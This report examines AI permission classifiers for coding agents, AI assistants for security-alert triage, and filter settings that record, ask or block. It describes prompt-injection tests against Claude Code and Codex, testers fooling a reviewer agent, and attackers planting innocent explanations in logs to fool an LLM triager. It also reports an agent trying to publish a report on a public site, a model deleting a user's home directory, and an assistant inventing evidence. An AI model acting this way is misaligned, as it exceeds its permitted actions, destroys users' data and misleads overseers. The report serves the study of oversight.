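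Vonk (2026), a developer who had already chosen auto mode, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and Anthropic notified people whose default was changing, but many will still keep the default. Сизов reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used only auto mode for months. That is weak support for making it everyone's default, because the people who build Claude Code know far better than a new customer what the classifier is likely to miss.

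### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

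The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89.0%). Of these, the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Running a command only if both the classifier and the user approved it would have caught 943 commands in this experiment, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% with the classifier alone. To catch those six extra commands, every tester would have had to keep answering prompts. If each answered 50, that would be about 8,800 prompts per extra command.

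The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had nothing to do with the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Those commands probably looked more innocent to people too, which makes people less useful as a second check on the classifier.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the results, since people approved about 83% even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting.

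Developers working on their own projects might well do better, because they have something to lose and know which folders hold files they can't replace. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The choice of commands also matters, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and designed the study. If the commands resembled the kinds of action Anthropic tells the classifier to block, the test favoured the classifier.

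The published results also cover only dangerous commands. A filter that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so the 89% is impressive only if the classifier rarely blocks harmless commands. The 0.4% false positive rate suggests it rarely does, but that figure comes from a separate test on Anthropic's employees.

Even with these limits, the gap is very large. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as much as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54%. But Anthropic itself describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

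### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database.

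These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each mode caused serious harm, all of which the systems flagged. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also choose different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic's customer stories, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who usually works in auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

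About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but false positives alone could produce that figure. If each session contained 26 harmless actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 10% of sessions would include at least one mistaken block.

Two outside groups tested auto mode against simulated attacks. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

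Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. The result is mostly evidence of how well the models themselves resist these attacks. Neither company's test compared auto mode with a person approving prompts.

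### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic.

Neither figure directly measures how carefully users review commands or plans. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user can reject a safe plan because they want a different feature. Still, users who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading and judging many of them.

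Users can probably judge plans better than commands. They know what they want, and a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. To judge a command, they may have to work out its effect on parts of a system they have never looked at. They also see a plan before the work begins, while requests to run commands keep interrupting them while they are doing other things.

But a plan can't cover everything the agent will try. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Nobody reviewing a plan beforehand would have seen that step, because Claude tried it only after the upload failed. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

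The classifier may also work better when users are specific. It often fails by misjudging what the user has consented to, and an instruction like "delete my local branches but leave the server alone" gives it a clear limit. The user then decides what the agent may do, and the classifier does the repetitive checking. This depends on people continuing to think tasks through in advance, which they may do less as they get used to letting the agent run. Vonk had dropped Claude Code's plan mode by June, when he moved all his work to auto mode.

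Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That can be good advice even if the testers did badly, because an engineer checking a few commands on a system they know is in a much better position to judge them than a tester answering their fiftieth prompt.

### Hard denials and administrator settings

Users can overrule many blocks by telling Claude to go ahead. They can't overrule a hard denial, which covers actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves if they still want the action. This requirement preserves their control over their own files but makes it harder to give permission by reflex.

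Organisations can add their own hard denials. Administrators can also choose the mode in which everyone's sessions start, or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, though, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, Vorwerck reports. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro goes back to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. Both want to check what Claude says to other people on their behalf, even if the classifier would allow it.

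Fixed rules are more predictable than a classifier, and engineers at Nuro use them to block the most dangerous commands outright. But permission rules match things like a command or a file path, so they miss much of what people care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code with its built-in controls. No permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because that rule depends on what a file contains. An automated count found that the built-in controls covered 16.6% of the written rules, and checks by human annotators suggested that the true share was well below that. A classifier can try to apply the rules that the controls don't cover, though it will sometimes get them wrong.

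### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. If Codex requests permission to act outside it, a second AI agent decides in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

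In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overstepped. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code or steal data, but only 90.2% when the researchers included other attacks, such as destructive deletions. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This was the measure of convenience, and it shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions that users would allow. But if users approve almost everything, agreement with them is poor evidence that the actions were safe.

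OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. *Auto-review* says the reviewer typically sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, so it could check whether a job number came from a real search. This access could also expose it to text that an attacker has put in a file. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also can't catch harmful actions that the sandbox already allows.

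Trajectory Labs also ran its prompt injection scenarios against Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full access mode, which has no sandbox or reviewer, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Anthropic emphasises that 5.83% is worse than Claude's zero. But the drop from 19.03% is better evidence than Claude's result that such a system can stop attacks, because many attacks succeeded without it. The sandbox may account for part of the drop, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

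Codex users can overrule a single denial without turning the reviewer off. They open a list of recent denials and approve one action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Organisations can customise the policy, and their version takes precedence over an employee's own settings. Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

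Auto-review doesn't protect people who turn it off. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory, which normally holds their personal files. Trębacz and colleagues had warned in April that frequent approval requests drive users to full access mode.

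## AI assistants for analysts who sort security alerts

Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts raised by filters, and either close each one or escalate it for deeper investigation. Developers who tire of approval prompts can switch them off, but analysts can't do the same with alerts because reviewing them is their job. AI assistants now do part of this triage, and some close alerts that no person has read.

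### The work on one alert

Suppose a sensor at a university reports that a campus computer has contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Students use these tunnels for their own projects, but intruders also use them to control machines they have broken into. The analyst checks whether security databases list the outside address as malicious, then searches the centre's logs for the internal machine that contacted it. Another system links that machine's temporary network address to a device, and a register links the device to its owner.

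These systems don't share data, so the analyst copies a value from one browser tab into the next and waits. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that judgement takes only a small part of the time. If the owner is a student running a web server, the analyst writes a report and closes the ticket.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls such alerts "benign triggers". The detection rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate on that network. A rule that matched the pattern more precisely would still flag the student's tunnel, so someone has to know what is normal there.

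Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. Much of the later research cites *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study of 21 practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic. According to a summary by Ndichu and colleagues, the practitioners felt that their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms. Research reviewed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that false positives also contribute to burnout, along with workload and poor support from managers. The paper also cites a conflicting study, in which practitioners didn't consider false positives a primary problem and pointed instead to managers' focus on metrics.

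### Ranking, gathering evidence, recommending and closing

Some tools only rank alerts, putting the most suspicious first. Analysts still judge each alert they read, but if a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day and has time for 300, the ranking determines which 700 nobody reads.

Other tools gather evidence. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at and shows evidence for and against each possible classification, without recommending one. In a study of 13 people who weren't security analysts, the assistant raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%.

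A tool can also recommend a verdict, which saves more time, but the analyst may simply agree with it. Some tools can close alerts without an analyst. Ndichu and colleagues describe platforms that use confidence scores to close some alerts and escalate others, and in some cases contain the threat without human approval.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations, and most preferred assistance to automation in triage. As they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false positives and more about attacks that people would miss by relying on the model. The chief security officers among them were more likely to see automation as unavoidable because of the volume of alerts. One of these officers, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated triage of alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within a short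 time.

### Fourteen months inside a university's operations centre

Banstola and colleagues studied an assistant called the Companion in daily use. Two doctoral students on the team joined the security operations centre of a large university as analysts and worked regular shifts. Over about 14 months, they learned the analysts' routine and built the assistant around it. For the last four months, other analysts could choose to use it on real alerts.

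The analyst enters a ticket number, and a language model running on the centre's own hardware chooses a lookup, reads the result and chooses the next one. It then drafts a report in the centre's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst can see every query and every raw response, and makes the final decision. The Companion can only read data, so a bad run wastes time but can't close a ticket or disable an account.

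In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only three tickets. They normally attached screenshots of each lookup to their reports, and the Companion gave them only text. The researchers then had it capture a screenshot of every page it consulted. Over the final four weeks of the recorded period, analysts used it on 47.9% of the centre's tickets. The researchers also revised its standard instructions during this time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

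The screenshots made the drafts much easier to check. The model could describe a lookup falsely, but it couldn't produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the real page. But screenshots can't show the analyst which lookups the Companion should have made and didn't.

#### Trust and errors

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Six analysts contributed, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused at least some of the text on 98 tickets and kept the verdict on 72.

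| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

In 34 of the 36 cases where analysts changed the verdict, they made it less serious. They often had good reason. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign, 15 were about Cloudflare tunnels. The analysts knew that students run these tunnels all the time, but no system the Companion could search contained that fact. A practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious.

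But the analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, and a mistake in any of those would be a missed attack. The Companion may have been right every time, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't rule out attacks that both the Companion and the analyst missed.

The researchers found some errors. In one draft, the Companion reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference section linked to a sample of it. In another, it invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. This shows that one analyst was vigilant on one ticket, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts in general stayed vigilant. Analysts sent the Companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, but they could also check its queries without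 messaging it.

Analysts could rewrite the Companion's instructions, and the researchers conclude that those who shaped its behaviour trusted it more. The median overlap between draft and final report was 98.2% with instructions an analyst had written and 69.8% with the original ones. But telling the Companion to use an analyst's preferred layout would raise the overlap even if trust stayed the same.

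#### Time and skills

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the Companion but relied on the analysts' own estimates for manual work.

| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
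| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The figures for A3 suggest that the Companion saved time. Those for A5 could mean it saved time, made no difference or lost time, depending on how many of the tickets were complex. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones it handled well.

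The study didn't measure analysts' skills. Managers gave the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because beginners would be more likely to miss its mistakes. One analyst said it left more time to go into depth on a ticket, and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Most of the centre's analysts are students who are there partly to learn. The experienced ones had learned to investigate before they got the tool, so their results can't show how well a beginner would learn with it.

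### Microsoft's trial of its own assistant

Microsoft sells a Phishing Triage Agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested it on 167 outside security analysts, who each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the list. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had arranged them.

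The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono added errors to see whether analysts would catch them. For example, he gave a malicious email the verdict "not malicious" and an explanation that fitted its content.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' result | With the verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, agent right | Judged correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, agent right | Judged correctly | 88% | 82% |
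| Malicious, agent wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. Analysts evidently relied heavily on a verdict of "not malicious". This made them more accurate on harmless emails and much more likely to miss an attack when the agent was wrong, as one would expect from automation bias.

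The commercial product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never review them. Bono defends this design by arguing that analysts mostly agree with those classifications and that reviewing the emails takes a lot of time. He calculates that, if the agent makes no mistakes, analysts who review only the remaining emails find 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without AI. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1.

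The trial also shows that automatic closing would miss malicious emails that analysts could catch. Suppose an agent wrongly clears 200 of 1,000 malicious emails, a rate Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If the product closes those 200, analysts catch none. At the rates in the trial, analysts who saw the wrong verdict would catch 108, and analysts who saw no verdict would catch 166. So the results support hiding the verdict at least as strongly as they support hiding the email. Whether the extra catches justify the time depends on how many harmless emails analysts would have to read to find them.

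In an earlier Microsoft trial, 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's Security Copilot. Ndichu and colleagues caution that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial wasn't blinded.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score such as "20% likely to be an attack" helps an analyst only if it is accurate and the analyst knows what to do with it. Calibration adjusts scores so that about 20% of alerts scored 20% are attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, then work out when to escalate. They assume that missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating a harmless alert. If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert has an expected loss of 10p and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Escalating has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/11, or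 about 9%.

An analyst who sees "20%" may well think the alert is probably harmless and close it, although on these assumptions 20% is well above the 9% threshold for escalating. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore want the screen to show a recommendation alongside the score. In their simulation, one detector missed 23,693 attacks with a 50% threshold and 32,490 when a cautious simulated analyst required 70%. With calibrated scores and the 9% threshold, it missed 2,286, but false alarms rose from 12,959 at the 50% threshold to 20,396. No human analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir also changed the scores and the threshold together, so much of the gain may come from escalating more alerts.

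In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026), who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested styles of explanation with 24 participants. Half were security analysts and half were graduate students, and each judged four alerts with each style.

| What accompanied the AI's recommendation | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
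| Reasons in prose | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Participants read the prose fastest, but novices sometimes accepted it without question. The third style, the counterfactual explanation, made no clear difference in the phishing experiment. In this study, participants could move sliders to see how changing the evidence would affect the recommendation, which may have made them think harder about it. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right, so the higher accuracy could partly come from people following good advice more often.

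### How many alerts should people review?

Analysts make mistakes too, and reviewing more alerts gives them more chances to dismiss a real attack. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) simulate this trade-off in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. Their simulation uses illustrative values, and they haven't tested it against a real centre.

In the model, three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the alerts, picked at random, and the system acts automatically on all the others. Analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of the real attacks they review. A flagged attack is therefore lost only if an analyst both reviews it and dismisses it, which has a probability of 0.10r:

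detection = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10r)

Analysts also correctly dismiss 95% of the harmless alerts they review, so the share of harmless events that the system acts on is:

false alarms = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95r)

The formulas reproduce the published results almost exactly if the starting values are taken to four decimal places (0.9836 and 0.1426).

| Share reviewed | Detection, formula | Detection, paper | False alarms, formula | False alarms, paper |
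|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

For every 100,000 events, of which 2% are attacks as in the simulation, full review misses about 197 more attacks than no review but prevents about 13,300 actions against harmless activity. That is about 67 fewer false alarms acted on for each extra attack missed. Leaving aside the time review takes, analysts should therefore review everything if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio Chowdhury and Tanvir use, but nothing if it is 100 times as bad.

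Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share to review lies somewhere in between, but these formulas don't support that. Both are linear, so each extra percentage point of review has the same downside and the same benefit, and if the first point is worthwhile, all the others are too. The best share could fall in the middle if analysts became less accurate as they reviewed more, as alert fatigue would suggest. However, the model keeps their accuracy constant, and Aljumaily and colleagues leave fatigue to future work.

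The result also depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. In the model, they count as detected because the system acts on them. If they sat unread in a backlog, attack detection would rise with human review, from about 11% when analysts review 12% of alerts to 89% when they review them all (0.984 × 0.90r, where r is the share of alerts reviewed).

### When analysts see only what the tool escalates

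If a tool that closes alerts itself closes one for a real attack, that attack may get no further review. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical operations. Only a small part of the core research they examined comes from real operations.

Two later studies give reasons for caution. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs for AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The agents had to search the logs and then close or escalate each alert. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the agent might have looked in the wrong place. Having an agent review its own decisions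 made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

In the study's next system, one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. This was a large improvement, but the test was unusually easy in one respect, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated only the alerts from those two rules and missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms.

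Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the systems of a very large company. A language model doing triage removed 90% of the false positives, along with 31% to 44% of the attacks. It removed more attacks when the attacker had written an innocent explanation into a log field. Results were much better when a fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model then removed none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide in three simulated environments, though it removed four in three new ones.

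A centre that closes alerts automatically may find it hard to notice when one is closed wrongly. As with quarantined email, people can't report mistakes they don't see, so a tool that closes too many alerts will seem accurate. On the account by Sterz and colleagues, the analysts lack epistemic access. They may have full authority to reopen any alert, but they have no reason to pick one that was wrongly closed.

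Checking a random sample of closed alerts can easily miss the real attacks among them. If a tool closes 9,000 alerts in a week and three were real attacks, a sample of 200 has only about a one in 15 chance of including any of the three. A centre can learn more by planting test attacks and counting how many the tool closes, though this only covers attacks that someone thought to plant. Microsoft's trial suggests that people who check closed alerts should judge each one before seeing the tool's verdict.

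Automatic closing gives analysts a shorter queue with a higher share of genuine attacks, so they have more reason to take each alert seriously. But they see less of what is normal on their network. The university's analysts could dismiss the tunnel alerts because they knew what students there do. If a tool closes all such alerts, new analysts may have fewer chances to learn this, and they will need that knowledge when the tool escalates an unexplained tunnel.

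## Settings that decide whether a filter records, asks or blocks

Many security products let the customer choose what the filter does when it flags something. An administrator can set it to log the flag, wait for approval or block, and can change this setting later without changing the detector. Busy administrators often keep the default, so the maker's choice of default matters too.

### Three filters for AI prompts and answers

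A company that gives its employees a chatbot may want to screen what they type and what the model answers for problems such as prompt injection or customers' card numbers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell filters for this.

In "Inspect only" mode, Google's filter, Model Armor, logs a flagged prompt and the employee gets an answer as usual. In "Inspect and block" mode, it also signals the company's application to stop the prompt or the answer, and the application determines what the employee reads, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. That could be a specific message about sharing financial details or a generic error. Google recommends starting with "Inspect only", but Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* lists blocking as the default, so administrators who follow the recommendation have to change the setting.

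Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can block content, mask personal data with labels such as {NAME}, or detect content without acting on it (AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). Amazon added the detect mode in April 2025 so that customers could preview a filter's results before deploying it (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025)). In June 2026 it released a version for AI agents that has no blocking mode. This version returns scores between 0 and 1, and the customer's developers write their own thresholds and actions (AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). That gives developers more control at each step of an agent's work, but a manager may have to read the code to learn what the filter does.

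Microsoft's Azure filters include Prompt Shields, which looks for prompt injection and for users' own attempts to get around a model's rules. Both checks were on by default in late 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Administrators can set Prompt Shields to "Annotate only", which flags content to the application without blocking it. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to use that setting for the filters on hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering* at the time.

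| | Model Armor | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-only setting | Inspect only | Detect | Annotate only |
| Where the administrator finds flags | Google's logging service, if it is on | A trace returned with the response | Annotations returned with the response |
| What the user sees after a block | A message from the application | A set message in place of the content | Depends on how the application handles the error |
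| Default | Block | Depends on the product: the version for agents only detects | Prompt Shields on; other filters block medium and high severity |

Open Exam Prep's study guide *Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service* is the source for the Azure default severity levels in this report. In record-only mode, users of any of these products get a normal answer and no sign that the filter flagged anything.

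Whether users are told about a block can be a separate setting. Kong sells a gateway that sits between an application and a model and can pass requests through Azure's filter. By default, the gateway returns an error that mentions the block, but in "stealth" mode it returns only a generic error, according to Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*. An employee who gets the generic error could easily mistake it for a technical fault and keep retrying.

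Model Armor's record-only mode is useless unless the administrator has turned on logging. Yet for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, Google advises against the ordinary logging option because it can expose sensitive prompts to staff with access to the logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* suggests using audit logs that hold the filter's verdicts without the prompts, or keeping the full text in a more restricted store. A company that keeps only the verdicts can count flags but can't tell which ones are wrong, because it can't see the flagged text.

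If Model Armor stops working, another setting determines whether Gemini Enterprise lets all messages through unscreened or blocks them all, including harmless ones.

### A rollout with invented numbers

A staged rollout starts in record-only mode, then blocks for a small group, then for everyone. All the figures in this example are invented.

A company with 2,000 employees runs a prompt filter in record-only mode for two weeks. Employees send 200,000 prompts and the filter flags 1,000 of them, 200 with high confidence and 800 with medium confidence. Reviewers read a random 100 from each group and decide whether each prompt broke the company's security rules.

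| Filter's confidence | Flags | Violations in a sample of 100 | Estimated violations | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Medium | 800 | 5 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 200 | 800 |

If the company blocked everything the filter flagged, it would wrongly block about 800 of roughly 199,800 harmless prompts, or about 57 a day. Four out of five blocks would be mistakes, even with a false positive rate of only 0.4%. Blocking only the high-confidence flags would reduce wrongful blocks to about three a day (a false positive rate of 0.02%) and still stop an estimated 160 of the 200 violations.

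The estimate for the medium group is uncertain because it is based on five prompts. The true share of violations there could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, or about 13 to 90 of the 800 flags. If the violations in the sample were serious, the company might want to read more prompts from that group before deciding.

The company decides to block the high-confidence flags and keep logging the others. For the first week, it turns on blocking for only 200 employees, who get a notice with a button for reporting mistakes. Based on the trial, it expects about ten blocks that week, two of them mistaken. If employees report six mistakes instead, the company can return to record-only mode before blocking affects the other 1,800 employees.

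### What a record-only trial can't show

During the trial, all of the estimated 200 violations went through. A longer trial would give better estimates but let more violations through, so a company that already knows it is under attack may reasonably skip the trial and accept more mistaken blocks.

The reviewers also read only flagged prompts. Violations the filter missed are among the other 199,000, and the table can't show how many there are. Google recommends testing a filter on known good and bad examples as well.

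The trial also measures how people behave when nothing stops them. Once the filter starts blocking, attackers can probe it, as they could with Fable's visible safeguards. The company may therefore stop fewer than 160 violations in the next two weeks, even if the same attackers try just as often.

Employees also adapt to being blocked. Someone who can't paste a customer's complaint into the company chatbot may remove the card number, as the company wants, or paste the whole complaint into a personal chatbot account at home. Both reduce the number of violations in the filter's log, so a company that looks only at that number will count both as successes.

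A log entry doesn't show how much harm a mistaken block would have done. Forty harmless prompts that the filter would have blocked could all be idle questions, or they could include an engineer's request for help during an outage. The company would learn this only if employees in the pilot group reported it.

### Defender's approval levels

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects an organisation's computers, can be set to ask for approval, an option between recording and blocking. After an automated investigation finds a malicious file, Defender may quarantine it at once or wait for someone on the security team to approve, depending on the setting. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels of automation.

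| Level | Acts at once on | Waits for approval on |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All malicious files | Nothing |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Files in temporary folders | Files elsewhere |
| Semi, core folders | Files outside operating system folders | Files in operating system folders |
| Semi, all folders | Nothing | All files |
| No automated response | Nothing | Nothing, because no investigation runs |

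The middle levels are a sensible compromise, since wrongly removing a Windows system file can do much more damage than removing a temporary download.

If nobody answers a request for approval within seven days, it expires, which has the same effect as a rejection. This may happen often at small companies. Organisations that joined before 16 August 2020 and never sorted their computers into groups got the level that requires approval for every file, while later ones got full automation. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) suggests that some older customers may have spent years with Defender proposing fixes that nobody clicked to approve, in which case the approval setting would have worked much like record-only mode. Everywan sells a service that watches such alerts, so it benefits if customers worry about this, but its reading of the rules is correct.

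Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels. Some of that difference comes from the setting itself, because lower levels can leave a file in place until someone approves its removal. The figure doesn't count harmless files that Defender removed.

The approval levels may matter less in future. In September 2026, Microsoft stopped running these investigations as a separate feature and left detection and response to Defender's always-on antivirus. Its notice, *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), doesn't mention the levels. Everywan found all five still in Microsoft's documentation the day before the change.

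### Attack disruption acts first

Another part of Microsoft Defender, called automatic attack disruption, combines signals from computers, accounts and email to recognise an attack in progress, then cuts off whatever the attacker seems to be using. It can disable a user's account, block a suspect account from reaching protected computers, or stop a computer from communicating with others. A newer action isolates a computer from almost the whole network, leaving it connected mainly to security services.

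None of these actions waits for approval. Attack disruption is on by default, according to Partyka (2024) in *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft explains that it runs without manual approval even at the "Semi" level, where an administrator might assume that it asks first. To exempt a group of computers, administrators must set the group to "no automated response". They can also exclude particular accounts, devices or network addresses, though Microsoft advises against it.

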